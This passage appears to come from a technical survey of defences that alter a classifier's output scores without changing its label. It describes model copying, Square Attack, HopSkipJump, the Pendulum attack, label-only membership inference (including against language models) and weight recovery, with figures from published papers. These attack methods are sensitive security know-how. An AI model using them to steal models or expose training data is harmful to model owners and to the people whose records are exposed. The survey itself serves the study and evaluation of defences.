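GRAD² could keep the label if the owner required "dog" to score at least as high as every other class. These constraints are linear, so the problem would still be a linear programme, one whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums. Tang and colleagues' ModelGuard-W solves a linear programme of this kind and needs no surrogate.

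It assumes that the copier trusts the scores, so that the copy ends up predicting ỹ. Measured against the true scores, the copy's loss is −Σ yₖ ln ỹₖ, and the owner wants this to be as large as possible. The logarithm of the unknown ỹₖ makes the problem hard to solve directly, so Tang and colleagues swap the two vectors and maximise −Σ ỹₖ ln yₖ. The owner knows y, so each −ln yₖ is a fixed number, which we can call wₖ. The problem becomes

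maximise Σ wₖỹₖ

subject to these conditions, where l is the original top class:

- Σ ỹₖ = 1, and every ỹₖ ≥ 0
- ỹ_l ≥ ỹⱼ for every other class j
- Σ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε

The owner can remove the absolute values by writing ỹₖ = yₖ + aₖ − bₖ, where aₖ ≥ 0 is the amount added and bₖ ≥ 0 is the amount subtracted, and requiring all the aₖ and bₖ together to sum to at most ε.

For y = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), the weights are about 0.69, 1.20, 1.90 and 3.00. The least likely class has the largest weight, so the owner gains by moving probability to "cat". Each unit moved there from "dog" adds 2.30 to the objective, compared with 1.79 from "wolf" and 1.10 from "fox". With ε = 0.4, the owner can move 0.20 in total. Taking it all from "dog" gives

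ỹ = (0.30, 0.30, 0.15, 0.25).

This satisfies every condition, and it is the only optimum because no other move gains as much per unit. It produces a tie, which the condition ỹ_l ≥ ỹⱼ allows.

Requiring a minimum lead prevents this and only slightly reduces the effect. If "dog" must be at least 0.02 ahead, the owner takes 0.19 from "dog" and 0.01 from "wolf" and returns (0.31, 0.29, 0.15, 0.25). The objective then rises by 0.455 instead of 0.461, about 1% less.

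Ties are to be expected here, because a linear programme has an optimum at a corner of the permitted set, where some of the limits hold exactly, often including the label condition. Tang and colleagues show that without a distortion limit, the solution gives each of the other classes either zero or the same score as the top class, apart from borderline cases. The largest of the other scores fall to zero, and the smallest rise to match the top score. For this photograph, the result is (⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓), a three-way tie that excludes the runner-up. It is 0.93 from the true scores, so it is also the optimum under the distortion limit of 1.0 that Tang and colleagues use in their main tests. They report no loss of accuracy in those tests, so their software presumably resolved the ties correctly, but a customer's software might not.

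### Results against a copier who trusts the scores

Tang and colleagues compared several of these defences under the same conditions. Each defence had to preserve the service's accuracy, and Reverse Sigmoid, MAD and ModelGuard-W had a maximum L1 distance of about 1.0. The copier sent 50,000 images and trained a model on the responses. The table gives the copy's accuracy.

| Defence | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
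|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.3% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 79.5% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 86.9% |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 76.9% | 57.7% | 62.8% | 84.9% |
| MAD with the label constraint | 66.2% | 49.9% | 59.4% | 83.6% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 75.1% |
| Returning only the label | 72.5% | 49.1% | 55.5% | 83.5% |

The last row is the baseline. If a copy is more accurate than that, the altered scores are still helping the copier. Rounding and Reverse Sigmoid still help on all four datasets, so an owner who cared only about preventing copying would do better to withhold the scores. MAD makes the copy less accurate than withholding the scores would only on Caltech256, while ModelGuard-W does so on all four datasets. A copier who notices that the scores are making the copy worse can ignore them or try to recover the true ones.

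MAD's results are also weaker than the original paper suggests. MAD achieves a reduction of about 20% on Caltech256 and 30% on CUB200, but only 10% on CIFAR-100 and 4% on CIFAR-10. The two sets of experiments used different networks, and Orekondy and colleagues also tried larger budgets, so this doesn't contradict their finding. But an owner who can't distort the scores by more than 1.0 shouldn't count on a 20% reduction.

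All the defences look stronger against a copier who has only 1,000 real images and generates the rest by altering them. The copy of the Caltech256 classifier then reached 63.2% with no defence, 53.1% with Reverse Sigmoid, 8.5% with MAD and 4.9% with ModelGuard-W. This kind of copier uses each version of the copy to design the next queries, so early mistakes may compound.

ModelGuard-W and MAD were the only defences in the comparison that slowed the service down significantly.

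### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved away from guaranteeing the label. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) answers queries with a group of models trained to imitate the original while being hard to copy. The training balances these two aims and rewards imitation only on ordinary inputs, so the group's top-1 label can differ from the original's.

Wang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the logits and let the owner choose what share of labels stays unchanged. They scale the noise to the typical gap between the top two logits and fit a curve to predict how much a given amount of noise will reduce utility. Across more than 30 combinations of model and dataset, the predictions were off by about 1% on average. The copy's performance generally followed the chosen setting, so an owner can decide roughly how much protection to apply. The defence can keep 100% of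 the labels only if the noise is zero.

*ADS-C* adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers. Like MAD, the original method uses a hidden stand-in for the copy to find the change to each answer that would most harm the copy's training. The paper criticises earlier defences for not guaranteeing that each query keeps its top-1 prediction. This is true of Reverse Sigmoid, GRAD² and the noise transition matrix, but MAD-argmax does guarantee it, and ModelGuard-W would too with a rule against ties.

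## Misdirecting the search for inputs that fool the model

An owner can also alter the scores to mislead someone searching for an input that fools the classifier. The labels stay the same, but a change to the input that helps the search appears to set it back.

### How the search uses the scores

The lead of "dog" is its logit minus the largest other logit. The attacker wants to push this lead below zero with a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice. If the service doesn't return logits, the attacker can work out the lead from the probabilities.

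Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do this by random search:

1. Add faint vertical stripes to the photograph.
2. Pick a square at random and shift the colours inside it, keeping every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) within a fixed distance of the original.
3. Send the result to the classifier. If the lead has fallen, keep the change, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes.

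With changes limited to 0.05 per pixel, the attack succeeded on every ImageNet photograph that a standard network, ResNet-50, had classified correctly. It took a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. On another network the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were often enough.

Other attacks estimate the lead's slope from the size of each change in the lead, but Square Attack uses only whether the lead went up or down.

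### A search in one dimension

Suppose the attacker can change only the brightness of a photograph, and each step darker lowers the true lead of "dog" by 1. The last two columns show what the attacker would see under two defences described below.

| Brightness | True lead | Lead shown, linear | Lead shown, sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step brighter | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Original | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
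| 1 step darker | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 steps darker | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 steps darker | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 4 steps darker | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 steps darker | "wolf" leads by 0.5 | "wolf" leads by 5.5 | "wolf" leads by 2.6 |

With the true scores, the attacker darkens the photograph five times and gets "wolf". With the linear defence, the first step darker appears to raise the lead from 1.5 to 2.5, so the attacker discards it and tries a brighter version. This appears to lower the lead, but the true lead has grown to 5.5. Another step brighter would show a lead of 11.5, so the attacker is stuck. With the sine defence, both directions look worse from the start. The label is correct in every row.

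### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Both defences come from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA). They divide the possible leads into intervals of length τ and reverse the trend inside each one. If g is the true lead and a is the midpoint of its interval, the linear version aims for a lead of

a − α(g − a),

and the sine version aims for

g − ατ sin(π(1 − 2(g − a)/τ)).

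They set τ to 6, with α = 1 for the linear version and 0.7 for the sine version. The shown lead always stays in the same interval as the true one, which limits the harm to honest customers. A true lead of 17 becomes 13 in the linear version, but with ten classes the top score would be above 0.9999 in both cases.

The owner then looks for logits that have the target lead and also give the top class a well-calibrated score, p, which comes from temperature scaling. Starting from the true logits, 100 steps of gradient descent reduce

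|lead − target| + β · |top score − p|,

with β = 5. These aims can conflict. With two classes, the lead completely determines the top score. With ten classes there is some freedom, but a lead of 1 still limits the top score to between 0.23 and 0.73, however clear the photograph is. This matters mainly for true leads below 6, since above that the shown lead is at least 6 too.

Chen and colleagues compared the linear version with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial inputs, and with adding random noise to each input. The table gives accuracy before and during Square Attack, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

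| | No defence | Adversarial training | Input noise | AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| No attack | 94.78% | 87.02% | 91.05% | 94.84% |
| After 100 queries | 39.38% | 78.30% | 60.83% | 81.36% |
| After 2,500 queries | 0.09% | 67.44% | 49.15% | 80.59% |
| Calibration error | 3.52% | 11.00% | 6.32% | 2.46% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| No attack | 77.11% | 66.30% | 75.32% | 77.17% |
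| After 100 queries | 52.27% | 59.20% | 58.67% | 63.13% |
| After 2,500 queries | 9.25% | 51.11% | 50.54% | 62.51% |
| Calibration error | 5.42% | 5.03% | 5.79% | 4.30% |

The extra 2,400 queries gained the attacker almost nothing against AAA. AAA also improved calibration, so customers who use the scores may be better off on average. It raised the time per image only from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds. It did less well against QueryNet, an attack that trains copies of the classifier to guide its search. QueryNet cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 49.63%.

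AAA does not quite guarantee that the label stays the same. The published code measures the gap between the two largest logits without checking which class ranks first, and it never compares the final label with the original. If the target lead is close to zero, a step could raise the logit for "wolf" above the one for "dog". On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.06 percentage points, so at least six of the 10,000 labels changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to randomness, though they also call the method deterministic. Changes seem to be rare. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) found none among 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had got right. Adding a final check like MemGuard's would guarantee that the label is preserved.

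### Attackers who change direction

An attacker who knows about the linear version can keep the changes that seem to raise the lead. In the brightness example, this leads straight to "wolf". Chen and colleagues tested this attack, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 queries fell to 57.31%, compared with 81.36% under the ordinary attack. They designed the sine version in response, and accuracy with it stayed at 76.41%. They also argued that real attackers wouldn't know which defence they faced and would have to use queries to find out.

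Two groups have since exploited a weakness of the sine version's own in the same way. Their attackers look for decreases until they get stuck, then for increases until they get stuck again, and so on. In the example, an attacker stuck at 0.3 switches to increases and darkens the photograph through 1.4 and 4.6 to 5.7. Switching back to decreases leads to 2.6 and then to "wolf". The attacker could also have gone the wrong way at the start by making the photograph brighter, so this approach takes many more queries. Dashtbani and colleagues, who call it the Pendulum attack, raised the success rate against the sine version on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries, up from 115.

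Fu and colleagues propose a replacement, Dashed Line Defense, which makes it unreliable to search for either decreases or increases in the displayed lead. Each interval has a rising line and a falling line, and the defence switches between them every 0.12 units of true lead. A true lead of 4.5 would appear as 4.95 on the rising line or 0.45 on the falling one. An attacker who lands on the falling line sees every smaller true lead in that interval as an increase. An attacker who looks for increases instead is misled on the rising line. The owner sets the displayed lead by adjusting the top logit directly, with no optimisation. The displayed lead is never negative, so the label stays the same.

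The true lead alone determines which line the owner uses. If the owner chose at random, an attacker could repeat a query until both answers appeared and then follow the larger one, which always falls as the true lead falls. Fu and colleagues say seeing both answers would take five queries on average, but the average is three if the two answers are equally likely.

The experiments tested several versions of Square Attack on ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier classified correctly. The table shows accuracy after up to 2,500 queries.

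| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Input noise | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep decreases only | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Change direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept half of the worse steps | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse steps less and less often | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

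Dashed Line Defense kept 60.9% accuracy against the attack tactic that hurt it most, while the two versions of AAA did worse than simply adding noise to the input. But that tactic is a weak attack, since it leaves even the undefended classifier at 58.1%. A tactic designed for the dashed lines might lower the defense's accuracy much further.

Fu and colleagues also prove that the ordinary attack has at most a 1 in 2,048 chance of success against the random version of their defence, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that the true lead starts at 6 or more and that no step changes it by more than 0.5. Many real attacks presumably don't meet those conditions. In the experiment, 27.7% of ordinary attacks succeeded against the standard version.

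### Random noise and random scaling

Noise makes the attacker's comparisons unreliable. Suppose a change lowers the lead by 0.1, but each measurement of the lead has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker then mistakes the improvement for a setback 47% of the time.

The owner can add noise to the input, as in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), which requires only that predictions not change "significantly". *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) says that its version "almost maintains" accuracy. In Fu and colleagues' tests, input noise changed 2.6% of the correct labels at the lower of two settings and 4.2% at the higher. Other defences add noise to the logits or inside the network, which can also change labels.

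Dashtbani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive number, redrawn for each query. This is temperature scaling with a random temperature, so it always keeps the label. They compared it with the alternatives on CIFAR-10, allowing 10,000 queries per image.

| Defence | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Success of Square Attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
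| None | 0 | 100% | 2.7% |
| Input noise, lower setting | −0.78 | 89.8% | 3.0% |
| Input noise, higher setting | −3.44 | 79.0% | 4.5% |
| Logit noise | −0.44 | 66.2% | 2.6% |
| Noise inside the network | −0.64 | 70.9% | 2.7% |
| AAA-sine | Not given | 45.8% | 2.2% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 4.5% |

The result for random scaling is less impressive than it looks, because the defence comes close to returning only the label. About 99% of the multipliers are above 10, and multiplying a lead of 2 by 10 already gives the top class a score of almost exactly 1. The calibration error also matches the classifier's error rate of 4.47%, as it would if every top score were 1.

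Random defences are also vulnerable to averaging. When the attacker averaged 25 outputs at each step, Square Attack succeeded 76% of the time against random scaling and 97% against the lower setting of input noise. AAA and Dashed Line Defense always return the same output for the same input, so averaging doesn't help the attacker.

### Attacks that use only labels

All these defences can work only against attackers who rely on the scores. Decision-based attacks use only the label, so a defence that never changes the label can't affect them. Chen et al., Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. all acknowledge this.

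*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which searches without using scores. It starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random pixels. It then makes small random moves towards the dog photograph, keeping each move if the label is still wrong. Brendel and colleagues used it to fool two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai, ignoring the scores that the service returned. The changes were usually larger than those needed to fool standard research models.

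*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses queries more efficiently. It repeatedly halves the distance between a wrongly labelled image and the original to find the boundary where the label changes. It sends the model about 100 slight variations of the image at that point and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then steps in that direction and searches for the boundary again, this time closer to the original.

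These figures are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They come from separate experiments on different photographs, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Attack | Uses | Queries | Largest change to any pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 11 (median) | At most 0.05 |
| SignHunter | Scores | 39 (median) | At most 0.05 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1,000 | 0.057 (median) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 5,000 | 0.017 (median) |
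| Boundary Attack | Labels | 5,000 | 0.234 (median) |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 20,000 | 0.030 (median) |

Without scores, the attacker needs roughly 100 times as many queries for a typical photograph. The Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries to reach its smallest change, but far fewer to find one that people would hardly notice.

Chen and colleagues argue that label-only attacks are a minor threat because they need so many queries. As evidence, they report that one such attack, RamBo, lowered an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 94.78% to 94.74% after 2,500 queries, with the overall size of the change (its L2 norm) limited to 1.0. But RamBo was a weak choice for this test. HopSkipJump fooled another CIFAR-10 network with a median change of 0.56 after only 1,000 queries.

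Attacks that ignore the scores may even need the fewest queries to get around AAA. With 1,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on about 70% of images while changing no pixel by more than 8/255, or about 0.03. The Pendulum attack's successes took nearly three times as many queries on average, even though it allowed changes of up to 0.05. A label-preserving defence can therefore raise the number of queries needed for an adversarial input from dozens to perhaps a thousand. That could still matter to an owner who charges for queries, limits them or watches for suspicious patterns.

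Label-only attacks also need fewer queries than they once did. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, still describe the number of queries as a major obstacle to using such attacks in practice. Their attack uses momentum from earlier steps to predict where the search is heading and needs fewer queries than 13 earlier methods.

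## Why an attacker who reads only the label is unaffected

Label-preserving perturbation doesn't affect attackers who use only the top-1 label, because that label stays the same. Attacks like HopSkipJump, which search for adversarial inputs using only labels, therefore work equally well however the owner changes the scores. So do label-only attacks that infer training-set membership or copy the model.

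### The argument

Suppose an attacker ignores the scores and reads only the labels.

1. For every input, the defended classifier gives the same label as the undefended one. This is the guarantee.
2. The attacker decides what to send next, and what to conclude at the end, from the labels received so far and from data and random numbers that the attacker already has.
3. The attacker's first query is therefore the same with or without the defence. It gets the same label, which leads to the same second query, and so on to the end.
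4. The attacker reaches the same conclusion either way, and so succeeds exactly as often.

Altering the scores without changing the label does not affect an attacker who reads only the label, whatever the attacker's goal and however many queries the attack takes. To affect this attacker, the owner would have to change some labels or do something other than alter scores, such as limit queries. An exact tie for first place might cause errors in the attacker's software, but it would also cause them in an honest customer's software.

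Designers of these defences recognised the problem early. Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, proposed moving each score slightly in the direction that most enlarges an attacker's training steps. Changes of 0.003 made copies of their digit classifier do little better than guessing, while at least 99.9% of the labels stayed the same. They concede in a footnote that an attacker can turn the scores back into labels and "revert to the original black-box attack method". That original attack, by Papernot and colleagues, used only labels. Kilcher and Hofmann gave their attacker the scores because commercial services usually return them and the defence needs something to alter. They reply that copying from labels is much less efficient, so getting round the defence "can be very costly".

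### Why returning only the label is at least as secure

An attacker who receives altered scores can ignore them and use only the label, so no label-preserving defence can be more secure than returning the label alone. Lee and colleagues accept this limit for their own defence and describe their aim as forcing the attacker to discard the probabilities.

Most such defences will be less secure than returning only the label, because the altered scores still carry some information about the true ones. The two options are equally secure if the owner computes the altered scores from the label alone, for example by returning (1, 0, 0, 0) whenever the label is "dog". But those scores are no more useful than the label, and altered scores are worth returning only if customers can do more with them.

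ModelGuard-W's altered scores harm only attackers who trust them. The attackers in Tang and colleagues' experiments did trust them, and their copies were less accurate than copies trained on labels. An attacker who knew about the defence would use the labels instead.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, by Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, introduces the term "confidence masking" for defences that hide the signs of membership in a model's scores but leave them in the model. The term covers MemGuard, rounding the scores, and returning only the largest few. It echoes "gradient masking", which refers to defences that hide the slopes an attacker follows to find adversarial inputs.

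The argument doesn't establish how much an attacker can achieve with labels or how much effort that takes, which only experiments can determine. If labels revealed nothing about the training data, hiding the scores would be a complete defence against membership inference.

### The gap attack

The simplest label-only attack on membership takes one query per record. The attacker calls the record a member if the classifier labels it correctly and a non-member otherwise. The attacker needs to know the record's true class.

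Suppose half of the records that the attacker tests are members. The attacker is right about a member whenever the classifier is right, so the success rate on members equals the training accuracy. The attacker is right about a non-member whenever the classifier is wrong, so the success rate on non-members is 1 minus the test accuracy. Averaging the two gives

½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

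The attack is named after the gap between a classifier's accuracy on its training records and its accuracy on new ones. Song and Mittal trained a classifier on the Texas100 hospital records that classified 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of new records correctly. By the formula, the attack's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4818/2, or 74.1%. A label-preserving defence can't change this result because it changes neither of the classifier's accuracies.

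The formula also shows that something was wrong with MemGuard's original tests. The accuracy figures Jia and colleagues report imply that the gap attack would be right 69.8% of the time on Location, 74.2% on Texas100 and 63.5% on CH-MNIST, with or without MemGuard. On Texas100 and CH-MNIST, the gap attack would slightly beat the best attack they report against the undefended classifier (74.0% and 63.3%). Yet with a large enough distortion budget, the accuracy of every attack they tested fell to about 50%.

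An attacker who has the scores can read the label from them, so a score-based attack should do at least as well as the gap attack. If it does worse, the defence has probably disrupted that particular attack without protecting the training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap attack as a check.

### MemGuard against simpler attacks

Song and Mittal ran four attacks against MemGuard, including the gap attack, which they call the correctness attack. The other three each compute one number from the scores and compare it with a threshold. The attacker sets a separate threshold for each class using a shadow model. The confidence attack uses the score of the true class. The entropy attack measures how spread out the scores are. The modified entropy attack also takes the true class into account, so a confident wrong answer counts as highly uncertain.

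| Attack | Location, no defence | Location, MemGuard | Texas100, no defence | Texas100, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack in Jia and colleagues' tests | 81.1% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
| Correctness | 68.7% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Confidence | 76.3% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Entropy | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| Modified entropy | 78.1% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 74.0% |

As expected, the correctness attack did exactly as well with MemGuard as without it. The best attack on the defended classifier was right 69.1% of the time on Location and 74.2% on Texas100, far above the 50.1% and 50.3% originally reported.

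MemGuard lowered the best attack's accuracy from 81.1% to 69.1% on Location and from 79.4% to 74.2% on Texas100. The confidence and modified entropy attacks ended up within half a percentage point of the correctness attack, so in these tests the scores revealed almost nothing beyond the label. A label-preserving defence can hardly do better, because it cannot affect the correctness attack, which uses only the label.

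Song and Mittal attribute the original result to attackers who didn't know enough about the defence. Four of the six attacks ignored it, and the other two were designed without knowledge of how it generated the noise. Most of the attacks also sorted the scores, which discards the label, so they had no way to check whether the classifier was right. This seems to be a simpler explanation for the result. The entropy attack can't check this either, and it too fell close to chance.

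### Measuring confidence with labels alone

The gap attack treats every correctly classified record as a member. To do better, a label-only attacker needs to know how confident the classifier is, and can find out by sending it slightly altered copies of the record.

Logistic regression shows why this works. In a two-class model with score p and weights w, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the label changes, is

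|ln(p/(1 − p))| / ‖w‖.

The distance rises with the model's confidence. If ‖w‖ is 1, an input with a score of 0.95 is 2.94 from the boundary and one with a score of 0.60 is 0.41 away. An attacker can measure this distance using labels alone, and therefore learn as much as from the score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected roughly the same of neural networks, because a network is almost linear near any given input. They tried three kinds of attack.

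In the augmentation attack, the attacker shifts the photograph by a pixel or two, or rotates it by a few degrees each way, and records which versions the classifier gets right. A small neural network, trained on a shadow model's outputs, uses this record to predict whether the photograph was in the classifier's training data. With well-chosen shifts or rotations, this attack beat the gap attack by three to four percentage points on CIFAR-10.

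The boundary-distance attack uses HopSkipJump to find the smallest change to a record that alters its label, and calls the record a member if that change is large enough. A record that the classifier gets wrong has a distance of zero. On CIFAR-10, about 2,500 queries per record were enough to match the best attack that used the scores.

The attacker adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the classifier still labels it correctly. If the data is binary, the attacker instead flips some of the values at random. With fewer than 300 queries, this attack did better than the other label-only attacks.

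Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tested the strongest possible version of MemGuard, which could change the scores in any way that kept the label the same. The label-only figures in this table use boundary distance for MNIST and noise with 10,000 queries per record for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Label-only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
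| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

On the first four datasets, the label-only attack clearly beat the gap attack, and it either beat the attack that used the undefended scores or came within four percentage points of it. The label-only attacker sent thousands of queries about each record, while the score-based attacker looked at a single vector, so this doesn't mean that labels contain more information than scores.

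On Adult, a dataset of census records, an attacker who made 10,000 queries did no better than the gap attack, which uses only one. Even the undefended scores added only 1.2 percentage points, so extra queries had little room to help.

Most of these classifiers were badly overfitted, because Choquette-Choo and colleagues followed earlier work in using small training sets. Their attacker also knows the classifier's architecture and training method and has other data of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, every attack became weaker as the training set grew. But reducing overfitting doesn't always weaken an attack. When they trained a classifier on shifted copies of its photographs, its test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the gap between its training and test accuracy narrowed. The augmentation attack still became more successful, because the classifier had also learned to recognise the shifted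 copies that the attacker sent.

### When most candidates are not members

All these figures are for a pool in which half of the candidates are members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues defend this split with the example of an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies but not which. Usually members are much rarer, and false alarms matter more. As is now common, *LeakBoost* (2026) measures how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

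The gap attack does badly by this measure because it flags every non-member that the classifier gets right. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 hospital records, 100 of which are members, against the Texas100 classifier. The attack flags practically all 100 members, along with about 5,100 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 2% of the flagged records are members. The attacker can still be nearly sure that any record the classifier gets wrong was not in the training data, because the classifier gets almost none of its training records wrong.

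Attacks that measure distance or resistance to noise are more flexible, because the attacker can raise the threshold until false alarms are rare. Accuracy on a half-and-half mixture of members and non-members doesn't measure how many members they would then find. The label-only attack on HAMP found more than a quarter of its targets with very few false alarms, but those targets were deliberately mislabelled, which probably made them unusually easy to identify. If a classifier predicts "truck" for a photograph of a cat that was labelled "truck" in the training data, it has almost certainly memorised that photograph. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that their attacks worked better on outliers, records unlike most others. People with unusual records may therefore be the most exposed to a label-only attack, whatever its average accuracy.

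### Language models

A label-only attacker who targets a language model sees the generated text but none of the probabilities. The same argument applies if the model uses greedy decoding.

Labels seem to be a weaker source of information when the target is a pre-trained language model. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) compares three earlier label-only attacks with attacks that use the probabilities. The label-only attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.55 in 12 of 16 test settings, where guessing would score 0.5, and between 0.68 and 0.73 in the other four. The attacks that used the probabilities scored between 0.53 and 0.83 across all 16. A company may therefore gain more from hiding a language model's probabilities than from hiding an image classifier's.

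Newer attacks try to estimate the missing probabilities from the text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes one called PETAL, which relies on a correlation between meaning and probability: the closer the model's own word is in meaning to the word that actually comes next in a passage, the higher the probability the model is likely to have given the actual word. The attacker combines these similarities into a score for the passage and, if the score is high enough, classifies the passage as a member of the training data. The paper itself is about whether the training data covered a particular entity rather than whether it contained a particular passage, on the grounds that this is closer to people's concerns about privacy and copyright.

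### Copying a model from its labels

Lee and colleagues tested their defence, Reverse Sigmoid, on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who copied the classifier using only its labels. Although the defence also changed some of those labels, after 19,200 queries the copy agreed with the original on 78% of images, compared with 82% for a copy trained on the true scores. The defence had seemed to halve agreement when the attacker used the altered scores.

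With the true scores, a copier needed 4,800 queries to reach 78%, so a copier without them needed four times as many. Lee and colleagues also say that their defence can force an attacker to use up to 64 times as many queries. That number comes from MNIST, where a copier with the true scores reached 97% agreement using 300 images and a label-only copier reached 96% using 19,200. The 64 is a ratio of images, not queries, since both copiers could send up to 50,000 queries. Needing more images is still an obstacle for anyone who has trouble finding suitable ones, such as medical scans.

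Orekondy and colleagues found that a copy trained only on labels was often nearly as accurate as one trained on the full scores. With 50,000 queries, the difference was in many cases less than one percentage point, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.2 points. The largest drop was 23.4 points, on the 200 bird species of CUB200. Tang and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, with drops of about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CUB200. With 200 classes, 50,000 queries provide an average of only 250 labels per class, compared with 5,000 for ten classes.

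Orekondy and colleagues tested an attacker on CIFAR-10 who ignored the scores from MAD-argmax or Reverse Sigmoid and used only the labels. In the best case for the attacker, the copied model was as accurate as one made with no defence in place. They call the unchanged label a "pitfall" of defences that preserve accuracy.

Copiers have also found better ways to use labels. In *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang and colleagues, 2021), the copier uses the unfinished copy to guess which part of a photograph is responsible for the label, covers that part, and sends the photograph again. If the label changes, the new one shows which other class the photograph resembles, which is the kind of information the scores would have given. The table shows the accuracy of copies made with 30,000 label-only queries.

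| Dataset | Original classifier | Best earlier method | Black-Box Dissector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.56% | 75.62% | 80.47% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.45% | 89.85% | 91.57% |
| Caltech256 | 78.40% | 58.84% | 63.75% |
| CUB200 | 77.10% | 34.64% | 44.43% |

On CUB200, the copy is still far worse than the original, so withholding the scores offers some protection there, at least against a copier with this many queries.

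**Copying without the training data.** *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) describes an attacker who has none of the victim's training data. One network generates images, the victim labels them, and the copy trains on the results. Improving the generator would normally require the gradients of the victim's scores, but the attacker sees only labels and uses the copy's gradients instead. The generator also has to produce a balanced mix of classes, because the copy learns little about classes that rarely appear. To keep the images realistic, the method starts from unrelated photographs or from artificial pictures of overlapping shapes. For CIFAR-10, it used about 8 million queries, compared with 4,000 million for an earlier label-only method. Comparable attacks that used the scores needed about 20 million, so a better method can more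 than make up for the missing scores.

**Graph networks.** A graph neural network classifies items by their connections as well as their own features. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) used 100 label-only queries to copy a network trained on the Physics dataset, and the copy reached 91% accuracy. The best earlier attack needed about 5,000 queries and the service's internal representation of each item. They build most of the copy without contacting the service. They then sort their own data into 100 clusters, request the label of one typical item from each, and train only the last part of the copy on those labels. For some graph tasks, even a network with random weights extracts useful features, so the copier needs little more than a few labels from the victim.

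### Recovering the weights

Some researchers go further and try to recover the network's parameters, using methods from codebreaking. The usual target is a network of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. The network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the boundary between "dog" and "wolf" is flat until a neuron switches, where it usually bends.

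An attacker can find these bends using labels alone. The attacker looks for a point where the label changes from "dog" to "wolf", then follows the boundary until it bends. Several bends caused by the same neuron reveal its weights, except for their overall scale and sign. The attacker then works out the sign, which determines which side of the bend the neuron is active on, and moves on to the next layer.

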